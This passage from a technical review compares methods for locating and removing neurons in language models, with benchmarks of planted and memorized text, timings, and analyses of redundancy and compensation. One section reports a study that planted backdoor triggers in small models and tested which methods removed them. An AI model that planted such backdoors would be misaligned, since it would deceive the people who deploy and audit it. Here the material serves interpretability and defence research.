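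Neurons whose activation is exactly zero at every position need no run. Models that use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, can have many such neurons on a short text. Pythia-6.9B uses GELU, a smooth function whose output is often close to zero but almost never equal to it, so skipping neurons with very small activations would make the results approximate.

Storing numbers with fewer digits makes each pass faster, but it can hide the effects the sweep is meant to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters in a 16-bit format and measured its loss on its written reasoning about mathematics problems. Removing one neuron had a median effect of 0.000024, while a dummy change about the size of a rounding error moved the loss by about 0.0001, or about four times as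 much. Neurons with large effects could still stand out, but much of the ranking below them would be noise. Higher precision would reduce the rounding error but slow the sweep.

Finally, a researcher can use more GPUs. The ablations don't depend on each other's results, so the work divides almost perfectly. Eight GPUs would finish the 8.5-hour sweep in about an hour, and a hundred would finish all 500 texts in under two days, but the total would still be 4,250 GPU-hours. To use fewer than one run per neuron, researchers have to screen the neurons with a score that takes less computation or remove them in blocks, and either way they lose the measured score for every neuron.

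### Recent experiments

Timings in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) allow an estimate of how long a neuron sweep takes with newer code. The paper reports exact scans that remove one attention head at a time, with 48 prompts per scan. A scan of GPT-2 small's 144 heads took 2.9 seconds on one GPU, and a scan of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads took 180 seconds. Scan time is proportional to the number of units removed, so if removing a neuron takes as long as removing a head, scanning all 458,752 neurons of the Llama model would take about 22 hours for the 48 prompts, or 28 minutes per prompt.

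That is about 18 times faster than the sweep of Pythia-6.9B, although the two models are similar in size. Differences in text length, hardware and numerical precision could all contribute. Precision seems to matter within the scans too, since GPT-Neo-1.3B took almost as long per head as Llama-3.1-8B, which has six times as many parameters. GPT-Neo's memory use suggests it ran with four bytes per parameter, while the Llama model ran with two.

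So a full sweep on a handful of short prompts can now run overnight for a model of this size. Even so, recent studies of neurons in language models tend to use ablation only after another method has narrowed the search. Timings from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) help explain why. The study used relevance patching, which, like gradient scoring, sends one signal backwards through the model. Scoring all 131,072 neurons of Pythia-1B at one token position took about 40 seconds for 400 examples on one A40 GPU. Checking one set of neurons by intervening on the model took one or two seconds, so checking each neuron separately at that speed would take between 36 and 73 hours.

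Mishra measured the individual effect of each neuron in 50 groups of 100, about 2% of the model's 250,880 neurons. The whole study, which covered four models and also removed attention heads, used about 75 GPU-hours on an H100 data-centre card.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's neuron count therefore includes every expert, but the computation in a pass depends only on the experts in use. OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has 16 layers, 64 experts per layer and 1,024 neurons per expert, for a total of 1,048,576 neurons, twice as many as Pythia-6.9B. But each token uses only about 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters, so a sweep takes less than half as many operations as one on Pythia-6.9B. If the router never selects an expert on a given text, all of that expert's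 neurons score exactly zero and don't need to be run. Few neurons can be skipped this way except on the shortest texts, because different tokens go to different experts and 80 tokens are enough to reach most of them.

Researchers have removed larger units from these models. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed whole experts from six layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, starting with those the router weighted most heavily, and measured the loss at 500 token positions for each combination. Removing the top expert in a layer raised the average loss by 0.009 to 0.082, depending on the layer.

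*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) zeroed neurons in large sets in six models. The study ranked the neurons in each layer by their importance for each of nine kinds of text, then zeroed the top 10% for one kind at a time. This takes nine altered versions of each model, while an exhaustive sweep takes one for every neuron. With the set for code zeroed, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. The models need this tenth of their neurons for programming, but the experiment doesn't measure what any single neuron contributes.

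## How well does it find the right neurons when that can be checked?

Chang and colleagues tested localization methods on two benchmarks. In INJ, they planted a new sentence in a chosen set of neurons and counted how many of those neurons each method found. In DEL, they took a text the model had memorized during its original training, removed the neurons each method located for it, and measured how much the model forgot. Zero-out ablation did far better than random choice on both benchmarks, but the two methods that learn a mask did much better still and took a small fraction of the time.

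### INJ: planting a sentence in known neurons

INJ uses 156 sentences that define things people first heard about in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The models' training data is older, so they cannot have memorized the sentences already. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Choose 1% of the model's output vectors at random, across all layers.
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence, leaving every other weight fixed, until the loss falls below 0.05. At that point the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
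3. Run a localization method on the trained model, with the first token as the prefix and the rest of the sentence as the suffix.
4. Take the method's top k per cent of neurons in each layer and compare them with the neurons whose output vectors were trained.

The test measures recall, the share of the trained neurons that the method returns. Each of the 156 sentences gets a fresh copy of the model and a new random choice of vectors, and the reported recall is the average over all sentences. Chang and colleagues also ran the test with only 0.1% of the vectors trained.

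This table gives the recall in per cent when they trained 1% of the vectors and each method returned 1% of the neurons:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-out ablation | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
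| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this test, each method returns as many neurons as the researchers trained, so the share of trained neurons it finds is also the share of its returned neurons that are correct. In GPT2-XL, they trained 3,072 neurons. Zero-out ablation found about 126 of them, compared with about 31 for random choice, so about 2,946 of the neurons it returned were wrong.

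Returning more neurons helps only partly. With 5% of neurons returned, zero-out ablation reached 53.8% on GPT-2 small, 13.7% on GPT2-XL and 21.4% on Pythia-2.8B. Hard Concrete reached 87.4%, 48.1% and 72.1% on the same models.

### Why recall is lower on the larger models

Zero-out ablation's recall on GPT2-XL is only a sixth of its recall on GPT-2 small. Model size is not the only difference between the two tests, because 1% of a larger model is also a larger number of neurons. Sorting the zero-out results by the number of trained vectors separates the two effects to some extent:

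| Model | Share trained and returned | Vectors trained | Zero-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1% | 37 | 54.1% |
| GPT2-XL | 0.1% | 307 | 14.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1% | 328 | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 1% | 369 | 24.9% |
| GPT2-XL | 1% | 3,072 | 4.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 3,277 | 10.6% |

Recall falls steeply as the number of trained vectors rises. Chang and colleagues suggest that information is easier to find when it is concentrated in fewer weights. Storing a single sentence does not require 3,000 vectors, so each one probably holds a small part of it, and removing one neuron then changes the loss very little. Model size may also matter, since GPT-2 small has the highest recall of the three models with 300 to 370 trained vectors.

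When the share of vectors trained in GPT2-XL rose from 0.1% to 1%, Hard Concrete's recall fell by just over a third, from 47.5% to 29.7%, while zero-out ablation's fell by more than two-thirds. Spreading a sentence over many neurons therefore hurts a method that tests them one at a time more than a method that tests them together.

### DEL: removing the neurons of a memorized text

For naturally memorized texts, nobody knows which neurons are the right ones, so DEL judges a method by what happens when the neurons it picks are removed. Chang and colleagues used 100 texts for GPT2-XL and 500 for each Pythia model. They found the Pythia texts by searching 102,400 sequences from the training data. To qualify, a text needed a suffix that the model could predict with at least 90% of tokens correct and could generate on its own to within 20 character edits.

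They then removed the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the bottom one. At 0.5%, this is about 1,500 neurons in GPT2-XL and 1,600 in Pythia-2.8B. They measured three effects:

- Forgetting of the target text, as the drop in accuracy. Accuracy is the percentage of suffix tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point.
- Damage to the other memorized texts, as the average drop in accuracy on them.
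- Damage to general ability, as the change in perplexity on 2,048 random sequences. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. It was 10.18 for the intact GPT2-XL and 5.58 for the intact Pythia-2.8B.

The test switches off the located neurons instead of retraining them because a method is then unlikely to succeed by accident. Retraining the located weights can make the model forget a text even if they never stored it, whereas switching neurons off should work only if the model uses them.

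With 0.5% of neurons removed, the results were as follows, with accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | GPT2-XL: target | Other texts | Perplexity | Pythia-2.8B: target | Other texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | 0.11 | −53.2 | −10.5 | 0.56 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | 0.17 | −45.1 | −7.0 | 0.49 |
| Zero-out ablation | −46.1 | −4.8 | 0.09 | −25.9 | −2.5 | 0.35 |
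| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | 0.05 | −30.3 | −2.1 | 0.18 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | 0.16 | −25.5 | −6.1 | 0.20 |
| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.03 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.02 |

All five methods find neurons that matter much more to the target text than to other texts. Zero-out ablation does fairly well on GPT2-XL, where removing the neurons it finds leaves the model able to predict only about 53% of the target's tokens. Pythia-2.8B can still predict about 73% after the same test, compared with 46% when Hard Concrete chooses the neurons.

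On Pythia-2.8B, some of the mask methods' advantage comes with more damage to other texts. Removing 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowers the score on the target text by 29.0 points and on other texts by 3.7. Removing 0.5% with zero-out ablation lowers them by 25.9 and 2.5. Hard Concrete therefore needs about a fifth as many neurons for a similar amount of forgetting, but those neurons are no more specific to the target. On GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete is better in both respects at 0.1%, lowering the target score by 34.6 points and the score on other texts by 2.4, compared with 29.8 and 3.1 for zero-out ablation.

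On Pythia-2.8B, removing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients makes the model forget more of the target text than removing those chosen by zero-out ablation, and does less damage to the other texts and to perplexity. This holds whether 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons are removed. Integrated gradients also takes about a twelfth as long as the exhaustive zero-out sweep.

Zero-out ablation does not win in DEL, even though its scores come from the same operation the benchmark uses. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of removing one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of removing many. They attribute the mask methods' success to learning about many neurons at once.

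The removals also show that the memory of a text is spread over the layers. In GPT2-XL, removing the top 0.1% of neurons from each of 47 layers erased more of the target than removing five times as many neurons from one layer, unless that layer was one of the bottom layers, where removal damages every text. This held for zero-out ablation, integrated gradients and Activations.

### Do the benchmarks agree on a ranking?

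Chang and colleagues report that INJ and DEL rank the methods consistently, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by zero-out ablation and integrated gradients, and then Activations. In their tables, the gap between the mask methods and integrated gradients is statistically significant in nearly every comparison they tested, even after correcting for multiple tests.

The ranking of the other methods is less certain. On Pythia-2.8B, with 0.1% of vectors trained and 0.5% of neurons returned, Activations finds 52.5% of the trained neurons, integrated gradients 30.2% and zero-out ablation 26.6%. Although Activations takes a single forward pass, it beats zero-out ablation on this model at every number of returned neurons when 0.1% of vectors are trained, and also when 1% are trained and 5% of neurons are returned.

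Zero-out ablation has higher recall than integrated gradients in all six INJ settings on GPT-2 small, but lower recall in all six on Pythia-2.8B. On GPT2-XL, the two methods are never much more than two points apart. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the differences between these two methods are significant. They repeated part of INJ with 328 sentences and again with new random choices of vectors, and the results barely changed, but neither repeat included zero-out ablation.

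### What INJ may get wrong

INJ treats every trained neuron as a correct answer, but some may not matter. During training, the gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a neuron is almost inactive on the sentence, its vector hardly changes, and removing it later has almost no effect. Chang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that every trained weight contributes, which is partly why they included the 0.1% setting.

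This problem can't explain most of zero-out ablation's misses, though. In the Pythia-2.8B setting where zero-out ablation finds 26.6% of the trained neurons, Hard Concrete finds 86.7% using only the model and the sentence.

INJ can also mark a neuron as wrong when the model does need it. A neuron that helps with English in general gets a high zero-out score because the model depends on it to predict the sentence, but it counts as an error in INJ because training didn't store the new sentence there. Some of the low recall probably reflects this difference between the neurons the model depends on and the neurons where training stored the sentence.

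Activations may have an unfair advantage because its scores grow with the length of the output vectors, which INJ trains. If training makes these vectors longer, Activations could find them by length alone. This would fit its better results when only 0.1% of vectors are trained, since each vector then has to change more. Chang and colleagues do not report whether the lengths changed. Boglioni and colleagues looked for similar traces in their own planted models by training a classifier to pick out the planted weights by their values. It did hardly better than guessing, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.485 against 0.438.

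### What DEL may get wrong

Damage to other texts is hard to interpret in DEL. Chang and colleagues count every other memorized text as one the model should keep, even if it is closely related to the target. As with the mailing addresses, Hard Concrete picks overlapping neurons for the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets, and for quotations from poems, the Bible and Shakespeare. The other methods confuse similar groups of texts. Some of these quotations appear together on web pages, so the model may well have learned them together. If so, a perfect method would damage the related texts too, and would get a lower DEL score even though it had found the right neurons.

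Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give evidence that natural text is especially hard to separate. They trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In a second set of models, they instead repeated random token strings attached to stories. They then located neurons with integrated gradients and with a pruning method, and removed them. Integrated gradients removed the random strings well but was less effective on the natural stories. With both methods, removal harmed the model's general ability more when the memorized text was natural.

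In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated texts change only a reserved group of neurons in each layer, and let all other texts change only the rest. Switching off the reserved neurons still made the model worse at predicting unseen text, and the damage grew as training went on. They attribute this to the two groups adapting to each other during training. So knowing exactly where a text is stored may not be enough to remove it without harming the rest of the model, and collateral damage in DEL is weak evidence that a method chose the wrong neurons.

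DEL also measures importance only by setting neurons to zero, which Chang and colleagues list as a limitation. This suits zero-out ablation and the mask methods, which all depend on switching neurons off. Another replacement value could change the results.

Neither benchmark tests whether the located neurons are the only set that would work. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines this for small sets of neurons that it describes as good predictors of a model's factual errors. The predictions held up across models and datasets, but the selected neurons were not unique. The study recommends five checks before anyone claims to have localized a behaviour, including whether the selection is stable when the data are resampled and whether intervening on the neurons beats a baseline. A behaviour learned in ordinary training may not have a single correct answer, as INJ does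 by construction.

### A rerun on small models

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) retested all five of Chang and colleagues' methods, among eleven ways of removing memorized text by switching off neurons or weights. Most of their experiments use very small models, with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters, trained on number sequences or Wikipedia. They planted two kinds of unwanted material in the training data. "Noise" means sequences with some tokens randomly changed. A "backdoor" is a trigger after which the model has to repeat one fixed token.

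The main measure is the percentage of planted sequences that the model completes word for word. For each method, the researchers tried several settings, such as the share of neurons to remove, and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and general performance. The table shows results for four-layer models. Each cell gives the percentage still memorized, followed by accuracy for the number models and perplexity for the Wikipedia models.

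| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.7 / 97.0% | 99.5 / 97.0% | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Zero-out ablation | 29.3 / 92.9% | 99.5 / 97.0% | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 / 94.7% | 0.2 / 96.9% | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Slimming | 3.0 / 90.3% | 25.3 / 96.0% | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 / 87.7% | 0 / 95.5% | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 |
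| Activations | 0 / 87.4% | 0 / 96.4% | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 / 96.1% | 0 / 96.8% | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 |

Zero-out ablation's results are erratic. On Wikipedia with noise, it removed all the planted sequences and barely changed the perplexity, the best result of the five neuron methods. On the number sequences, it was the worst of the five. It left the backdoor untouched, while Activations removed it completely and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. None of the five removed the Wikipedia backdoor.

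These results don't fit Chang and colleagues' ranking well, although the tasks are quite different. Here a method has to remove a whole class of planted sequences and may switch off up to 10% of the neurons, so a method that finds a few important neurons for one text could still do badly. Even so, the gap between zero-out ablation and Activations on the number sequences is too large to dismiss as a small difference in scoring.

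BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced, was the most consistent method. It learns which individual weights to switch off, using a training objective that rewards forgetting and penalizes damage to other text. Zero-out ablation scores each neuron only on the text to be forgotten.

Running time depends heavily on model size. Zero-out ablation took between 27 and 58 seconds on these models, which have only about 2,000 neurons. Integrated gradients took between 17 minutes and an hour and a half, although it is the faster of the two on Pythia-6.9B. For Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, the researchers left out both methods and one of their own because all three needed too much time or memory.

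The tests on the larger models used the memorized texts that Chang and colleagues collected. Before any removal, Pythia-2.8B completed 53.5% of them word for word, with a perplexity of 22.0 on ordinary text. Hard Concrete reduced this to 8.7% and raised the perplexity to 31.8. Activations reached 8.9% with a perplexity of 27.9, and BalancedSubnet 9.1% with 23.0. Activations, the neuron method that needs the least compute, thus reduced memorization about as much as Hard Concrete with a smaller rise in perplexity, which is another exception to the common ranking.

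### Planted personal data in larger models

INJ plants one sentence at a time, training the model on nothing else. Boglioni and colleagues point to this as a weakness, and their testbed of planted personal data, LACUNA, comes closer to ordinary training. They mixed invented personal profiles into billions of tokens of normal text and trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the mixture. Training on the normal text could change every weight, but each of six groups of profiles could change only its own random 5% of the weights eligible for planting. Three groups contain data to delete, and three contain data to keep.

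They then applied three existing deletion methods and checked whether the weights that changed most were the ones holding the data. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct weight scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both locate parts of the model before changing them, scored 0.500. SimNPO, which trains the whole model to forget, scored 0.515. A method given the correct weights scored 0.915. The scores for the larger model were almost the same.

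Even so, after SimNPO the model reproduced only 17.7% of the tokens in the addresses it was supposed to forget and retained all of those it was supposed to keep. Forgetting on its own is therefore poor evidence of localization when a method can change any weight. This supports Chang and colleagues' decision to allow only removal in DEL.

Boglioni and colleagues did not test zero-out ablation in LACUNA, and they planted the profiles in scattered weights rather than whole neurons, so the paper does not show how well the method would do. A version for neurons looks feasible, because in early trials the models memorized the profiles about as well when the groups were made up of complete neurons and attention heads. But the models did not memorize enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. If planting in neurons also needs about 5% of them, the correct set would contain tens of thousands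 of neurons in a model the size of Pythia-6.9B. INJ suggests that zero-out ablation finds a smaller share of the correct neurons as their number grows.

A different approach is to train a model on chosen texts without controlling which neurons store them. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, each up to 256 times. They also trained matching models without the insertions. The models memorize the texts as they would in ordinary training, but researchers can set how often each text appears, which they usually can't do. No one knows which neurons store the texts, so these models could support a test like DEL but not one like INJ.

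## Why does removing neurons one at a time mispredict removing many?

In DEL, zero-out ablation did worse than the mask methods at choosing neurons to remove together. Its scores can mispredict a joint removal because the effects of separate removals often don't add up. Neurons can duplicate or cancel each other's effects, later layers can compensate for a removed neuron, and the loss function is curved. In published tests, the error ranges from almost nothing to a factor of more than a hundred.

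### Effects that do not add up

In the three-neuron example, the neurons contributed 2, −1 and 1 to the margin, and their single scores were 0.566, −0.078 and 0.186. Removing several of them together gives these results:

| Neurons removed | Margin left | Sum of single scores | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and third | −1 | 0.753 | 1.186 |
| first and second | 1 | 0.488 | 0.186 |
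| second and third | 2 | 0.108 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0.674 | 0.566 |

Added together, the single scores underestimate the damage from removing the two helpful neurons by more than a third. Each score starts from the intact margin of 2, where the loss curve is fairly flat. With the first neuron gone, the margin is 0 and the curve is steeper, so removing the third neuron adds 0.620 to the loss instead of 0.186. When one neuron helps and the other harms, the sum is too high.

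All the error in this table comes from the curve. The neurons' contributions to the margin add up, so scoring neurons by their effect on the margin would predict every row exactly.

That remedy fails once later layers respond to several neurons together. Suppose neurons A and B each send a signal of 1 to a later layer, which adds the two signals and caps the sum at 1. The margin is 6 × min(A + B, 1) − 3. In the intact model, the sum of 2 is capped at 1, so the margin is 3. Removing either neuron alone leaves a signal of 1 and the same margin, so each neuron scores zero, whether measured by the loss or by the margin. Removing both lowers the margin to −3, cuts the probability of the right token from 95% to 5%, and raises the loss by 3.

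Adding up the scores of individual neurons overestimates their joint effect when the neurons work in sequence. If neuron C does nothing except activate neuron D, removing either one destroys the same contribution, and removing both does no further harm. Their scores then add up to twice the joint effect.

The usual measure of such departures is the interaction between two neurons:

interaction of i and j = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing i) − (effect of removing j)

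The interaction is 3 for A and B, and about 0.43 for the first and third neurons in the table. Larger sets also have interactions among three or more neurons. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that the effect of removing any set is the sum of its single-neuron effects and its interactions of every order. For a set of 12 neurons, that sum has 4,095 terms, and removing neurons one at a time measures only 12 of them.

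The same paper proves that some backups can't be detected by any score computed one unit at a time on the intact model. In its constructed example, a backup and a useless unit have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed, but the backup becomes important once another part of the model is gone. Using the gradient doesn't help. A small change in neuron A, for example, leaves the total above 1, so its gradient is zero too.

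### Six neurons that cover for each other

The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are an example of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the six neurons, as a group, had passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency. In the six layers containing these neurons, they switched off every other feed-forward neuron except the few "always on" ones. They then removed every possible subset of the six and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from those of the intact model.

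| Removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the worst pair | 0.65 |
| the worst three | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. Keeping it and removing the other five gives a divergence of only 0.68. Yet removing it alone changes almost nothing, because the others can replace it. Keeping just the neurons in layers 5 and 12 and removing the other four can limit the divergence to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A ranking based on single removals would hardly distinguish the strongest neuron from the weakest.

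The choice of measure explains little of the jump from one removal to two. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two equal changes in the same direction would have four times the effect of one, but the worst pair raises divergence dozens of times as much as any single neuron does. A bigger limitation is that the other neurons in those layers were already off. In the full model they might provide further backup or interfere, so these figures are not the scores an ordinary sweep would produce.

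Shilov and colleagues also found a group with almost no redundancy. Its seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, in layer 23, raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, which is more damage than removing all six "an" neurons does. A researcher removing neurons one at a time would easily find this one. The two groups come from the same model and the same search, so a researcher cannot tell from the model alone how redundant a particular behaviour will be.

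Redundancy can also extend well beyond six neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with a redesigned feed-forward block, in which some units distinguish function words such as "the" from content words. Removing one such unit changed the loss by less than 0.001. The study then removed the direction in the first layer's output that represents this distinction, which removes the signal from every unit that carries it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper concludes that training had spread the feature over many units, none of which is necessary on its own.

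### Cancellation and measurement noise

Mishra tested whether the effects of removing single neurons add up when much larger groups are removed. The test used the small reasoning model, where the median single-neuron effect, 0.000024, was below the rounding noise. To check whether the scores were repeatable, Mishra split the calibration texts into two halves, scored the neurons on each half, and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

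| Neurons removed together | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect on the loss of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which predicts that the model would improve, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was typically about a tenth of the size of the sum.

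Simple cancellation between neurons can't fully explain this mismatch, although Mishra attributes it to cancellation. If half the neurons help and half harm, their scores cancel in the sum just as their contributions cancel in the model, so the sum should be close to the group effect. A sum that is ten times too large and has the wrong sign requires either strong interactions or a shared measurement error.

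A shared error is plausible because the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic. If every score subtracts the same intact loss, any rounding error in that loss enters the sum 100 times but the group effect only once. An error of 0.00001 would shift the sum by 0.001, which is large compared with single effects of this size. The error would shift every group's sum in the same direction, and all 50 sums were negative. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the disagreement is due to rounding.

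The test is also limited to one small model and one kind of target, the loss on written reasoning about mathematics problems. Mishra says that the neuron scores came from attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing an activation, and that these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablations. It is unclear from the paper whether the summed effects were estimated this way or measured by real removals.

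The top of the ranking was still informative. Removing the top 1% of neurons, about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups of 1% to 10% raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. Noise can scramble the order of the great majority of neurons, whose effects are tiny, and still leave most of the important ones near the top.

### Later layers that compensate

Later layers often partly compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer's direct contribution to the predicted token changed.

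McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for a removed layer in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less when that answer had already lost support. In the middle layers, these effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributes 1 to the logit of the right token lowers that logit by only about 0.3. An earlier study had suggested that models learn to compensate from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because DeepMind had trained their model without dropout.

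The experiment removed whole layers, and much of the later evidence is about attention heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT2-XL and found that the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Slightly more than half of that came from the remaining components contributing more to the right answer. The model can therefore still compensate when several components are removed together, so joint removals can also understate what those components did in the intact model.

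In a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, three attention heads help the model produce "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three changes the model's margin for "Mary" by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would predict.

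Researchers disagree about what the other components are doing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes dormant backups that become active after the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. When the researchers changed those neurons' activations in steps, the contributions of later units changed in proportion:

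contribution of a later unit = its own part + γ × (strength of the earlier neurons' signal)

Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units "counterweights" because they oppose the earlier signal all the time, and removing the signal only ends that opposition. The straight lines also predicted the results of intermediate steps left out of the fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary" task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

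In a sweep, a truly dormant backup neuron scores zero and looks useless, while a counterweight neuron that opposes the right answer should get a negative score, which the usual ranking discards.

### Small sets that a model cannot lose together

The largest known gaps between single and joint removal come from searches for the units a model needs for everything it does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then switched them off one after another until the model broke down. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this took four units. They then tested every subset of the four:

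| Units removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9 | |
| one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| all four | 1.6 million | 11.4 |

The four single effects add up to a rise of 0.09, so the sum is too low by a factor of about 126. A 70-billion-parameter model broke down just as abruptly. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical unit removed, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with three.

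Most of the critical units in these results are entries of a feed-forward block's output, each of which combines contributions from all the block's neurons, rather than individual neurons. When Qin and colleagues instead switched off the ten highest-ranked units in the projections that produce the neurons' activations, perplexity in the same model rose from 17.9 to 73.6, which is serious damage but far less than the collapse in the table.

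Single scores can mispredict the size of a joint effect and still rank the units correctly. A rise of 0.01 is hundreds of times the median effect Mishra measured for one neuron, although the models, texts and units differ. A sweep might well rank all four units near the top without showing the effect of removing them together.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active across four kinds of task, and named them "keystone neurons". They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. Switching off 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, while switching off 90 random neurons had little effect. The general-knowledge test is multiple choice, so a score of exactly zero suggests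 that the model stopped giving usable answers. The main experiments remove all 90 at once, so they don't show how many must be removed to cause the collapse, or how the model would score with only one removed.

Sets like these are mainly a hazard for localization, because removing them makes a model fail at everything, including reciting a memorized poem.

### When single scores can be trusted

In some groups of neurons, the effects of removing each one do add up. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B and zeroed each of their 4,096 subsets while the model answered questions about capital cities. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of zeroing a subset with an R² of 0.99, and no pair interacted noticeably.

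Several features of the experiment favoured this result. Yavuz measured the margin, which avoids the curvature of the loss. All 12 neurons came from two layers, and removing them together lowered the margin by only 27%, so the model stayed close to its normal state. Yavuz also chose half of the neurons for their strong individual effects and the rest by a gradient estimate. Yavuz notes that this selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

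The fit was weaker on a harder task, with questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to work out "Simba" before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question about the main character, which usually made the model prefer "Simba". In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, subsets of these neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted from the neurons' individual effects. Only about 1% of pairs interacted strongly enough to measure.

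Even nearly additive effects look redundant when the outcome is a change of answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where removing the 12 neurons changed the answer, the set contained two separate subsets that could each change it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases with an intact margin below 4, and 4 of the 13 above it. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small margin takes fewer neurons to overturn. Tests that count correct tokens, as DEL does, have the same problem, since removing one neuron may change no tokens and removing a few more may change many.

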